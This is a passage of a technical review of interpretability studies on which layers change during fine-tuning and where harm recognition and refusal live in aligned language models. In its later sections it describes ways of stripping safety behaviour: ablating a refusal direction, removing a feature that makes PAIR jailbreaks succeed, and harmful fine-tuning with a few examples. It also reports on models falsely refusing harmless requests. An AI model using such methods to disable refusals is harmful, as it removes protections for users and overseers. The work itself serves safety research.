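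The fine-tuning objective affects how steep the profile is. Before any fine-tuning, Billa measured how much each objective's gradient at the last layer differed from the gradient of the model's original training objective. In eight of nine models, objectives whose gradients differed more tended to produce steeper profiles. This is a fairly weak test because each model had only four or five objectives.

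Larger models show a similar profile. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the top. The average activation, whose movement CKA can't detect, moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the top. Some of that jump probably reflects the growth of the residual stream, since a vector several times longer will usually move further.

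Fine-tuning on narrower tasks gives much the same result. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

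None of these results comes from further fine-tuning a model that was already aligned. Billa's models were not safety-trained chat models, and his objectives included neither instruction tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhao and colleagues studied instruction tuning, but they compared the tuned model with the base model. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether the same profile appears when someone fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests.

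### Do upper layers change more because training updates them more?

Activations in upper layers might change more just because training alters those layers' weights more. The training signal passes backwards from the output and can weaken on the way. Billa's optimiser, AdamW, partly compensates by adjusting each weight's step for the recent size of its gradients. But his default set-up also gave each layer a learning rate 5% lower than the layer above. Slopes were still positive when all layers had the same learning rate, so the learning rates can't be the whole explanation.

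Zhao and colleagues found that updates were larger near the top of OLMo2-13B. In a separate fine-tuning run, the attention weights changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. Layers with larger weight changes also had lower cosine similarity between the base and instruction-tuned models (correlation −0.79). They attribute the larger updates near the top to a training signal that weakens with distance from the output, but they didn't equalise the updates to test that.

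Billa did, with a control called equal-step. After each training step, he took the change $\Delta W_\ell$ that AdamW had made to the weights of layer $\ell$ and rescaled it:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell^{\text{old}} + \frac{\tau\,\|W_\ell^{\text{old}}\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Each step moves every layer's weights by 0.1% of their own size, in the direction AdamW computes. If the usual profile slopes only because the top layers receive larger updates, the slope should disappear.

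| Model | Block type | Objective | Ordinary slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | Missing words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | Next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
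| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | SimCSE | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a sequential block, as in Llama-type models, the MLP's input includes the attention output from the same layer. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP both take the state that enters the layer. Among the small models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective with sequential blocks and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Billa's count treats a slope of 0.018 for Pythia as zero.

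The objective mattered at least as much as the block type. Across the four small next-token models, slopes stayed positive in 7 of 8 cases with next-token prediction or a close variant (including the 0.018 slope), but in only 2 of 8 with contrastive objectives. Billa attributes this to contrastive objectives producing almost no gradient in the lower layers of these models. Equal-step then magnifies that small gradient, which is mostly noise. If that's right, the negative slopes are largely a product of the equal-step control and are weak evidence about ordinary contrastive training.

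At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both block types had positive slopes. Pythia's slope rose from zero to 0.265 while OPT's fell from 0.296 to 0.099, so their order reversed, although Billa describes the difference between them as narrowing. Each model has only one equal-step run at this size, and all the runs use next-token prediction, so it isn't clear whether size caused the reversal.

Billa interprets a slope that persists under equal-step updates as evidence of real depth structure in the model rather than a side effect of update size. One problem is that a single slope can hide the shape of the profile. With equal updates, Pythia-160m changed most in the middle, even though its slope was zero. The distance was 0.37 at the lowest measured depth, 0.96 at 40% of the way up and 0.48 at the top.

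Equal-step training also made the models change much more overall. Billa chose $\tau$ to keep the total comparable to ordinary training, but his per-depth results show that the summed Procrustes distance rose by a factor of about 2.6 for OPT-125m and 5 for Pythia-160m with next-token prediction. OPT's slope became steeper as its total change grew, but the final layer's share of the summed distance fell from 56% to 30%, so equal updates made the profile less top-heavy in relative terms.

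A third problem is that change inherited from earlier layers can build up with depth even when every layer's weights move by the same relative amount, so the slope could be positive even if no layer had a special role in the new task. The control gives good evidence that update size contributes to the usual profile, but it can't show that the remaining slope reflects how the model organises its processing.

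### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA generally produced less change than full fine-tuning in Billa's runs, and the difference was greatest in the lower layers. In BERT-base, trained to predict missing words with the same learning rate in every layer, the Procrustes distance under LoRA was about half that under full fine-tuning at the lowest measured depth (0.043 versus 0.088), but only about a tenth smaller at the top (0.308 versus 0.344).

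In Pythia-160m fine-tuned with SimCSE, full fine-tuning changed activations at 40% of the depth far more than LoRA did, with distances of 1.19 and 0.015. The gap was smaller at the final layer, where the distances were 0.63 and 0.48. But in RWKV, trained on next-token prediction, LoRA changed final-layer activations more than full fine-tuning did, with distances of 0.81 and 0.45.

Billa used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Practitioners usually set a higher rate for LoRA, so its smaller changes may partly reflect less progress on the task. Testing this would require comparing runs that had reached the same loss. Memory constraints also led Billa to use LoRA for every model above 1.4 billion parameters, so the results from 2.7 to 6.9 billion parameters don't cover full fine-tuning.

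The rank of the update also affects how much activations change, but the effect depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compares activations before and after parameter-efficient fine-tuning at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7. On sentiment and grammatical acceptability tasks, higher ranks produced more change, especially in the upper layers. On two paraphrase recognition tasks, CKA stayed high at the larger ranks, even in the final layer. If a single LoRA run changes the upper layers most, that pattern could therefore reflect the task and the chosen rank as well as the model.

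### Change over the course of training

Most studies compare models only before and after fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) also took measurements during training. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model with 26 layers, separately on four tasks. Three of these were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). For these three, Chopra used 2,000 training examples and measured layers 7, 13 and 22 on the same held-out texts after every 400 examples.

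He compared the raw activations from before and after training, and also passed both sets through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarities at layer 22.

| Task | Raw, after 400 examples | Raw, after 2,000 | Autoencoder features, after 400 | Autoencoder features, after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
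| WildJailbreak | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

Layer 22 changed more than layers 7 and 13 by both measures on every task, including refusals and mathematics. At layer 7, raw similarity never fell below 0.996.

Raw activations and autoencoder features changed on a fairly similar schedule relative to their total change, although Chopra emphasises that raw activations hardly move while features keep drifting. After 400 examples, between 73% and 80% of the final drop in raw similarity had happened, compared with 59% for the autoencoder features on MultiNLI, 71% on GSM8K and 81% on WildJailbreak. Only on MultiNLI did the features clearly keep changing for longer. The first measurement came after 400 examples, so we can't tell from these results whether the lower or upper layers began to change first.

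The size of the drop in feature similarity is also hard to interpret. An autoencoder feature is active only above a threshold, so a small movement of the residual stream can switch many features on or off. Random noise of the same size would also switch some. The features may well capture a change that raw cosine similarity misses, but a similarity of 0.557 doesn't mean that nearly half of what the layer represents has changed.

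### Data-oblivious critical layers

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the layers most affected by fine-tuning are determined by the model and stay much the same whatever the dataset. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it examines layer 12 of 32 most closely. Because that layer is well below the top, the paper appears at first to contradict the pattern of larger changes in the upper layers.

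The study measures how critical a layer is by restoring its original weights in the fine-tuned model and recording how much the test loss rises. Rankings from different datasets agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. The researchers then tried to predict the critical layers from the model before fine-tuning, by computing CKA between each layer and its neighbours. A low value means the representation changes sharply around that depth. In chat models, the sharp changes tended to coincide with the critical layers, but in a base model the link was weak.

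The prediction had some practical value. When the researchers trained only the five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the sharpest changes, test loss fell faster over the first 50 steps than when they trained the five with the smallest changes, and the result was close to that of training every layer.

This mostly doesn't conflict with Billa's result, because the two studies measure different things. If fine-tuning makes a useful change to the weights of layer 12, the resulting difference in activations may still be largest at layer 32. Billa's method would then find the most change at the top, while restoring the original weights would identify layer 12 as critical. However, the layers above have adapted to the fine-tuned version of layer 12, so some of the rise in loss after restoring it may come from that mismatch.

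Billa changed the training objective but kept the text the same, and the objective affected how steep the profile was. The critical-layers study changed the dataset but used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so its "data-oblivious" result doesn't show that the critical layers would be the same under a different objective.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) varies both the output format and the training tasks in a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Two versions trained on the same tasks, one to output discrete action tokens and the other continuous numbers, had a similarity of 0.917 to 0.938 at the last layer. Four versions with continuous outputs but different training tasks had a higher similarity there, 0.973 to 0.992. In this case, the output format mattered more than the choice of training tasks. The four-version comparison used only 30 images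 for each task set, and robot control is very different from chat, but the result fits the other two studies.

### Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

Li and colleagues tested this with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to a task. They masked informative words in the input, such as "tedious" in a film review, and used gradients to estimate how losing that information along each connection would affect the answer. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections. Disrupting these connections reduced task performance by 79% to 86%, while disrupting 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%.

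These important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to a layer's importance. But the scores measure what the fine-tuned model uses to do the task, including abilities it already had from pretraining, so a layer can be essential for translation even if fine-tuning didn't alter it much. This means the scores don't identify which changes produced the improvement.

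Zhao and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by choosing which layers to train. They divided each model into five equal segments and attached LoRA adapters to some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. For OLMo2-7B, training a single segment in the middle of the model gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. For OLMo2-1B, training only the top fifth, where activations normally change most, gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for adapters in every layer.

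They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned models. On a general knowledge test, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered the score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to support their suggestion that new knowledge is stored mainly in the middle layers.

Billa used the depth profile to decide where to put LoRA adapters. In Mamba, where change is strongly concentrated in the top layers, adapters in the most-changed layers did better than adapters in random layers in five of six comparisons. Results in BERT-base were mixed. On its original missing-word objective, adapters in the most-changed layers gave a higher final loss (2.44) than adapters in random layers (2.31) or adapters spread over the whole model (2.26).

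## Which layers carry harm recognition and refusal after safety training

Refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps. The model has to encode that the request is harmful, and that information has to make it refuse instead of answering. Different layers could handle the two steps. Safety training may have created only the second step, since pretraining could already teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

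### What safety training adds to the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on an artificial language so that they could decide exactly which inputs were unsafe. Each input combined an operation with some text to apply it to, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. In English, for example, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and reading about the history of bombs are both fine. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a "null" token that stood for a refusal. The team compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which here means raising the probability of the safe response while lowering that of the unsafe one.

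At each layer they computed the average activation for safe inputs, $\mu^S$, and for unsafe inputs, $\mu^U$. They then scored every input $x$, with activation $a(x)$, by how much closer it was to the safe average:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x) - \mu^U\| - \|a(x) - \mu^S\|$$

After safety training, the score $\tau$ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, and the gap between the two groups grew with depth. DPO and unlearning separated the groups more than supervised fine-tuning did. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed a similar pattern, but those comparisons were between chat and base models, so they include the effects of instruction tuning. The score also isn't adjusted for activation size, so if activations are larger in the upper layers, the gap will grow with depth even if the groups are no easier to tell apart.

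To find out what produced the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the weight change $\Delta W$ in the first MLP matrix of the last two layers. They found that it mostly produced outputs in directions the old matrix $W$ had hardly used. A two-number example shows how this can work:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

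With the old matrix, the second input number has no effect and the second output number is always 0. Suppose the second input number represents a cue that only unsafe inputs contain. A safe input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) both before and after safety training. An unsafe input (1, 1) gives (1, 0) before and (1, 1) after, so later layers can now treat it differently from the safe one.

In the trained model the separation was less clean than this, but $\Delta W$ had a much larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones, where it was close to zero. Changes from ordinary instruction tuning overlapped much more with the directions $W$ already used. Inputs that got around the safety training hardly activated $\Delta W$, and their activations resembled those of safe inputs.

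The team also multiplied $\Delta W$ by more than 1, which made the model from supervised safety training harder to jailbreak without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the geometry alone that $\Delta W$ contributes to refusal. But the team chose the last two layers because the clusters were farthest apart there, so the weight analysis doesn't show that safety training changes the upper layers most.

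### The refusal direction

Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster in Jain and colleagues' small model. A single direction came to account for 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for the leading direction among safe ones. Arditi and colleagues had looked for one such direction in 13 real chat models. For each layer $l$ and each token position $i$ near the end of the prompt, they subtracted the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

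$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_{i,\,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{i,\,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}$$

With $\hat r$ as the same vector scaled to length 1, removing the direction from a state $x$ means replacing $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

When the direction $r$ was removed from the residual stream at every layer and token position, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ to the stream at the layer it came from made them refuse harmless requests.

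The subtraction gives a candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on held-out prompts and chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests. The chosen vector also had to induce refusal when added to the model's activations on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests nearly unchanged. The researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might work just by raising the scores of words such as "sorry".

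The chosen layer supplies the most effective vector, but it may not be the layer that computes refusal. A vector taken from layer 12 might work because layer 8 first adds that direction to the residual stream, or because layer 20 uses it. Removing the direction everywhere can't distinguish these possibilities.

The direction also varies between models. Lee and colleagues discuss an earlier 2026 study that tried to predict, before any attack, how easily an aligned model would lose its refusals. Harmful and harmless requests were separable in every model family it covered, but the direction whose removal changed refusal was specific to each checkpoint (a saved version of a model). To monitor or protect that direction, a defender would therefore have to find it again for each model.

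### Several safety directions

A difference between two averages always gives one vector, even if several separate features contribute to it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, used a method that can find more than one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additional safety training on jailbreak prompts, half of the training set being harmless requests, and compared the states before and after. At each layer they fitted the best linear prediction of the new state from the old one:

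$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they decomposed $W - I$ into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributed to the change.

In the upper half of the model, each layer's leading direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Removing the leading direction at layer 25 eliminated refusal. Several smaller directions at layer 14 seemed to respond to particular jailbreak techniques. For each of these smaller directions, the table lists the most relevant words in an example prompt and its estimated contribution to the leading direction at layer 25.

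| Direction at layer 14 | Most relevant words | Contribution to the leading direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

Attribution scores like these are estimates, but Pan and colleagues also tested the sixth direction by removing it. The model then stopped refusing prompts from PAIR, an automated attack that often sets up an imaginary scenario and asks the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing. It still refused other kinds of jailbreak. This suggests that the model partly learned to recognise the form of known attacks, which might not help against a new one.

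Pan and colleagues also compared their directions with a refusal direction computed using Arditi and colleagues' method. In the lower layers, the refusal direction predicted the model's behaviour better than the leading direction of change did. Yet none of the first 100 directions of change had more than a near-zero cosine similarity with it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction combines many smaller safety features, which is possible because many small overlaps can add up. Alternatively, most of the refusal direction may have existed before this extra training and so doesn't appear among the changes. The model already refused ordinary harmful requests, and the training mainly extended this to jailbreaks.

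The leading direction's accuracy at predicting refusal stopped improving after about layer 15 of 32, but its predictions became more confident from layer to layer. This would happen if the lower half of the model determined whether to refuse and the upper half strengthened that signal. The plateau in accuracy doesn't show that the later layers are unnecessary, since they still have to turn the signal into words.

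The pattern also depended on the training method. With supervised training, one direction explained nearly all the change in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the final layer. With DPO, the number kept rising at the end. Pan and colleagues think this is because DPO trained the model on more varied responses. They also take the single direction in the first ten layers as a sign that training neither added nor strengthened anything there, but the number of directions measures only how concentrated the change is, and one direction could account for a very large change.

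### Whether safety data affects particular layers

Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, based on a comparison with three other tasks in Gemma 3 1B. He found the main directions in which training on each task moved the model's activations, then shifted the original model's activations along those directions and counted the autoencoder features that switched on or off. For the refusal data, he lists 30 such features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. None of the other tasks had more at layer 7 than at layer 22.

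The result probably comes from how he selected the features. He kept the ten most frequently switched features for each "outlier" direction, so the counts of 30 and 10 correspond to three directions and one. A direction counted as an outlier if the number of features it switched was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If none qualified, he took the top five instead.

For the refusal data at layer 7, one direction explained 89.3% of the variance. Chopra kept only enough directions to reach 90%, probably three in this case. The highest of three values can be at most about 1.41 standard deviations above their average, so none could qualify, and the rule for the top five would have selected all three. The count would then be large because the change was so concentrated, which is nearly the opposite of what a large count seems to show.

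The features don't look specific to safety either. An automated labeller classified only two of the 30 as related to safety. The concentration at layer 7 wasn't unique to refusal training, since one direction explained 68% to 79% of the variance there on the other tasks. Chopra's more direct measurements showed larger changes at layer 22 than at layer 7 for refusal training, as they did for the other tasks.

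In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect safety data with changes in the middle layers. They first observed that the refusals in safety datasets are repetitive. In the most repetitive of the three datasets they examined, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They thought this repetition might cause false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. For example, one of their test prompts is about how to "smash" an exam.

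Researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different proportions of safety data and analysed the resulting models with FlowLens, which pools the last-token states from all layers and finds their main axes of variation. They scored each model by the cosine similarity between its third axis and that of the model trained without safety data.

| Safety data in the mixture | Similarity score | False refusals |
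|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

False refusals mostly rose with the share of safety data. But the model refused 63% of the harmless test prompts even with no safety data, so repetitive refusals can explain only some of the false refusals. The falling similarity score is weak evidence of a cause, because the reference model scores 1 by definition and replacing general data with any other kind would probably change the axes too.

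Liu and colleagues then added a training penalty on the middle layers, and the score on a standard test of false refusals improved from 0.51 to 0.86. They say the penalty discourages the activations from varying along only a few directions. But the formula in the paper encourages this, because the loss falls as more of the variance lies along the leading directions. If the formula is right, concentrating the activations reduced false refusals, which contradicts the explanation that concentration causes them. The penalty may still be useful, and applying it to layers 30% to 50% of the way up the network gave the best balance of the three ranges tested.

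### How Li and colleagues located the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the most specific claim about location in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that a contiguous band of layers, which they call the safety layers, is the most important for recognising malicious requests. They first estimate the band roughly by comparing activations, then adjust its edges by changing the weights.

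For the first stage, they put every request into the same template, which ends with "### Response:". The last token is therefore always the same and starts with the same embedding, so any difference in its state at a later layer must come through attention to the tokens before it.

They recorded this last-token state at every layer for 100 normal and 100 malicious requests. Then they repeatedly drew two normal requests, $n$ and $n'$, and a malicious one, $m$, and measured how much farther apart the mixed pair was than the normal pair. With $v^k$ as the state at layer $k$ and $\angle$ as the angle between two states, the average gap over 500 draws is

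$$\mathrm{Gap}_k = \mathrm{avg}\big[\angle(v_n^k, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k, v_{n'}^k)\big]$$

Subtracting the normal pair's angle is necessary because any two requests differ somewhat. In the aligned models, the gap was almost zero in the first few layers, then widened quickly and levelled off. The rough estimate covers the layers from where the gap appears to where it first stops growing.

In the second stage, the team multiplied all the weights in a candidate band of layers by a constant and observed the effect on refusal. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious requests it answered from 29 to 9, out of 520. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so this test couldn't determine the exact edge of the band.

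Li and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal instead, counting how many of 721 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as how to kill a computer process, the model refused. They moved the upper edge of the band of layers until the number of refusals peaked, then did the same for the lower edge. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, already refused many of these requests, so they reduced its weights instead of increasing them and looked for the fewest refusals. The table shows the search for two models.

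| Llama-2-7b-chat layers, weights × 1.15 | Requests refused | Phi-3-mini layers, weights × 0.8 | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | None | 270 |
| 9–12 | 187 | 11–13 | 209 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 11–14 | 190 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 11–15 | 149 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 11–16 | 181 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 11–17 | 189 |
| 8–14 | 263 | 13–15 | 237 |
| 7–14 | 268 | 12–15 | 182 |
| 6–14 | 297 | 10–15 | 177 |
| 5–14 | 189 | 9–15 | 163 |

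The final bands, with layers counted from 0, were:

| Model | Safety layers | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 19% to 41% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 | 19% to 47% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 of 32 | 34% to 50% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 of 18 | 33% to 67% |

Li and colleagues describe these as middle layers, but both Llama bands are entirely in the lower half, well below the top layers, where activations normally change most during fine-tuning. The results roughly agree across four models from three companies, which suggests that the method is detecting a real effect in the lower and middle layers.

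The exact edges are much less certain. The search fixes the upper edge first and then moves the lower one, so it does not compare every possible band. In Phi-3-mini, the band from layers 9 to 15 gave 163 refusals and the chosen band gave 149, a difference of about 2% of the requests. Different prompts or a different scaling factor might move the edges by a layer or two.

The effect of scaling the weights is also hard to determine. Li and colleagues compare it to increasing a layer's influence, but if every weight matrix in a layer grows by 15%, the layer's output can grow by much more. The value and output projections act one after the other, so scaling both by 15% multiplies the attention output by about 1.32. Larger query and key weights also change which tokens the layer attends to. In the MLP, scaling all three matrices can increase the output by about 50%.

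In Llama-2, adding layer 5 to the scaled band reduced refusals from 297 to 189, close to the original 169. According to Li and colleagues, including an unimportant layer lowers the share of the amplified weights that concern safety. But layers 6 to 14 had the same amplified weights as before, so changing layer 5 must have altered the states that reached them or pushed the model away from refusing in some other way. Since this cancelled most of the effect of scaling, layer 5 may be relevant to refusal.

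A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process has failed to recognise that the request is harmless. Amplifying a layer would increase this kind of over-refusal whether the layer detected dangerous words or pushed the model toward refusing everything. The method therefore finds layers whose strength affects how readily the model refuses, but it doesn't show that those layers recognise malicious intent.

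Li and colleagues propose that the lowest layers of an aligned model process basic sentence structure, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the upper layers analyse meaning. They base this partly on attention patterns, since the lowest layers attended to words such as "how" and "the" while the upper ones concentrated on key phrases. This order is hard to accept literally because detecting malicious intent requires some understanding of what the request means. Attention patterns also don't show what information a layer has already received from the layers below.

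### Whether safety training creates the distinction

Li and colleagues also applied the angle comparison to the pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7b and gemma-2b. None showed a noticeable gap at any layer. They conclude that pretrained models can't tell normal requests from malicious ones and that safety training creates the safety layers.

Lee and colleagues trained probes that separated harmful from benign requests almost as well in base models as in aligned ones, which contradicts the first part of this conclusion. Both versions of each model received identical input tokens, including the chat template. The table shows the AUROC at each depth, with the base model first and the aligned model second.

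| Model | 30% depth | 45% depth | 60% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915 / 0.958 | 0.944 / 0.972 | 0.936 / 0.971 | 0.937 / 0.965 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907 / 0.946 | 0.932 / 0.970 | 0.944 / 0.976 | 0.944 / 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931 / 0.961 | 0.941 / 0.969 | 0.943 / 0.972 | 0.943 / 0.969 |

The aligned model scored higher in every case, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. The improvement was similar at all four depths, so it doesn't suggest a special band of layers. However, the shallowest measurement was at 30% depth, which is already inside the two Llama bands that Li and colleagues identified. A change that began in earlier layers could have reached all four depths through the residual stream.

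Vocabulary can't account for the high scores in base models, because word frequencies alone did much worse. The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that angles and probes measure different things. The two teams also studied different models, though, and only the Llama-3 family appears in both sets of base models, in slightly different versions.

An angle depends on the whole state, whereas a probe can be trained to use only one useful direction. For example, a state might have 4,096 numbers, each varying randomly between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Every state also includes the same vector of length 64, which is about as large as all the random variation combined. Harmful and benign requests differ in a single number, which averages +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones, and the shared vector is zero at that position.

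A probe that uses only this number has an AUROC of 0.92, about what Lee and colleagues found in base models. The angle between two benign requests averages about 60°, and the angle between a benign request and a harmful one averages only 0.016° more, a difference too small to see on a plot. A pretrained model can therefore contain a clear signal of harm even though Li and colleagues' method detects no gap.

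Suppose safety training then multiplies that one number by 20 in every state. The ranking of the prompts stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the number now makes up a substantial part of the state, and the angle gap grows to about 5°. In this example, training has created the gap without making harmful requests easier to recognise. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact numbers would differ, but the same thing could happen.

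Amplification of an existing harm signal would fit the other findings reasonably well. Jain and colleagues' clusters moved apart during safety training, and a larger signal changes distances as well as angles. In Pan and colleagues' model, the leading direction kept growing after its accuracy stopped improving. A more direct test would measure the size of the harm signal, relative to the rest of the state, in a base model and its aligned version. If the signal had grown several times over while the AUROC barely changed, that would suggest safety training mostly amplifies a distinction already present in the base model.

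The gap could also come from the response the model is about to generate, in which case part of what Li and colleagues call recognition is the beginning of a refusal. An aligned model begins most refusals with nearly the same words, so malicious requests should produce similar states at the position where the response starts. Li and colleagues did find that pairs of malicious requests remained similar in every layer. A base model has no standard refusal, so it would show no gap.

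### Recognising harm and acting on it

Base models provide the simplest evidence that harm recognition and refusal are separate. Their activations distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, even though they have not been trained to refuse. In safety-trained models, harmful fine-tuning can remove nearly all refusals while a probe still ranks most harmful requests above benign ones.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the upper half of the layers in the base model Llama-3-8B with the upper half from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The combined model answered questions much better than the base model but didn't refuse malicious ones. Its answers were coherent, so a general mismatch between the two halves probably doesn't explain the missing refusals.

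The base model's lower half probably supplied the aligned upper half with information about harm, since Lee and colleagues detected such information at 30% and 45% of the depth of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.944. Apparently the aligned upper layers couldn't use it in that form. Safety training may have strengthened the lower layers' signal or put it in a direction that the upper layers respond to. Either change would make the lower layers essential for refusal, even though the information itself came from pretraining.

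The experiment replaced half the model at once, so it doesn't show that layers 6 to 12 make this change. A more direct test would move only those layers from the aligned model into the combined one. If refusals returned, those layers would be enough to connect existing knowledge about harm with the upper layers that produce the response. If refusals didn't return, the connection would also depend on safety training in other parts of the lower half.

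## Where refusal breaks when an aligned model is fine-tuned again

Two studies from autumn 2026 traced refusal through the layers of models that had lost it. Their results seem to disagree, mostly because they measured refusal differently. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples and found that restoring the original activations about halfway up was enough to bring refusals back in most of them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples and concluded that the final layer was the main cause of the loss.

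### What the original probe still detects after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues trained six aligned chat models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, running each combination three times. With 100 examples, the refusal rate fell from at least 91% to 6% or less in every model. Training on fewer examples was less reliable. Five examples were enough to break refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but Tulu-3-8B (another chat model built on Llama 3.1) and OLMo-2-7B needed 25. Ten examples broke refusal in all three runs of OLMo-2-13B, but in a separately trained set of runs, neither five nor ten examples did.

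The probes from the original models still usually ranked harmful prompts above benign ones after these attacks. After attacks with 100 examples, they outperformed a classifier based only on word frequencies in 67 of the 72 combinations of model, depth and run. In Llama, their AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997 whether the attack used 5 examples or 100.

The old threshold often failed because the scores had shifted toward "benign". On a test set that was two-thirds harmful, the probe's accuracy in the worst cases was 0.33, the same as labeling every prompt benign. Lee and colleagues then reset the threshold so that about 5% of benign prompts would score above it. The table shows the resulting accuracy in three models after 100 harmful examples.

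| Model | 30% depth | 45% depth | 60% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.76–0.83 |

Labeling every prompt harmful would score 0.67, so the probe at 75% depth in OLMo-2-7B was nearly useless as a classifier. These figures are also somewhat inflated because the probe had been trained on the same prompts. In all three models, the probe worked better in the lower half than in the upper half. This decline could reflect a break near the middle, but it could also reflect changes inherited from lower layers building up with depth, so it isn't enough to locate a break.

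### The depth at which the original state restores refusal

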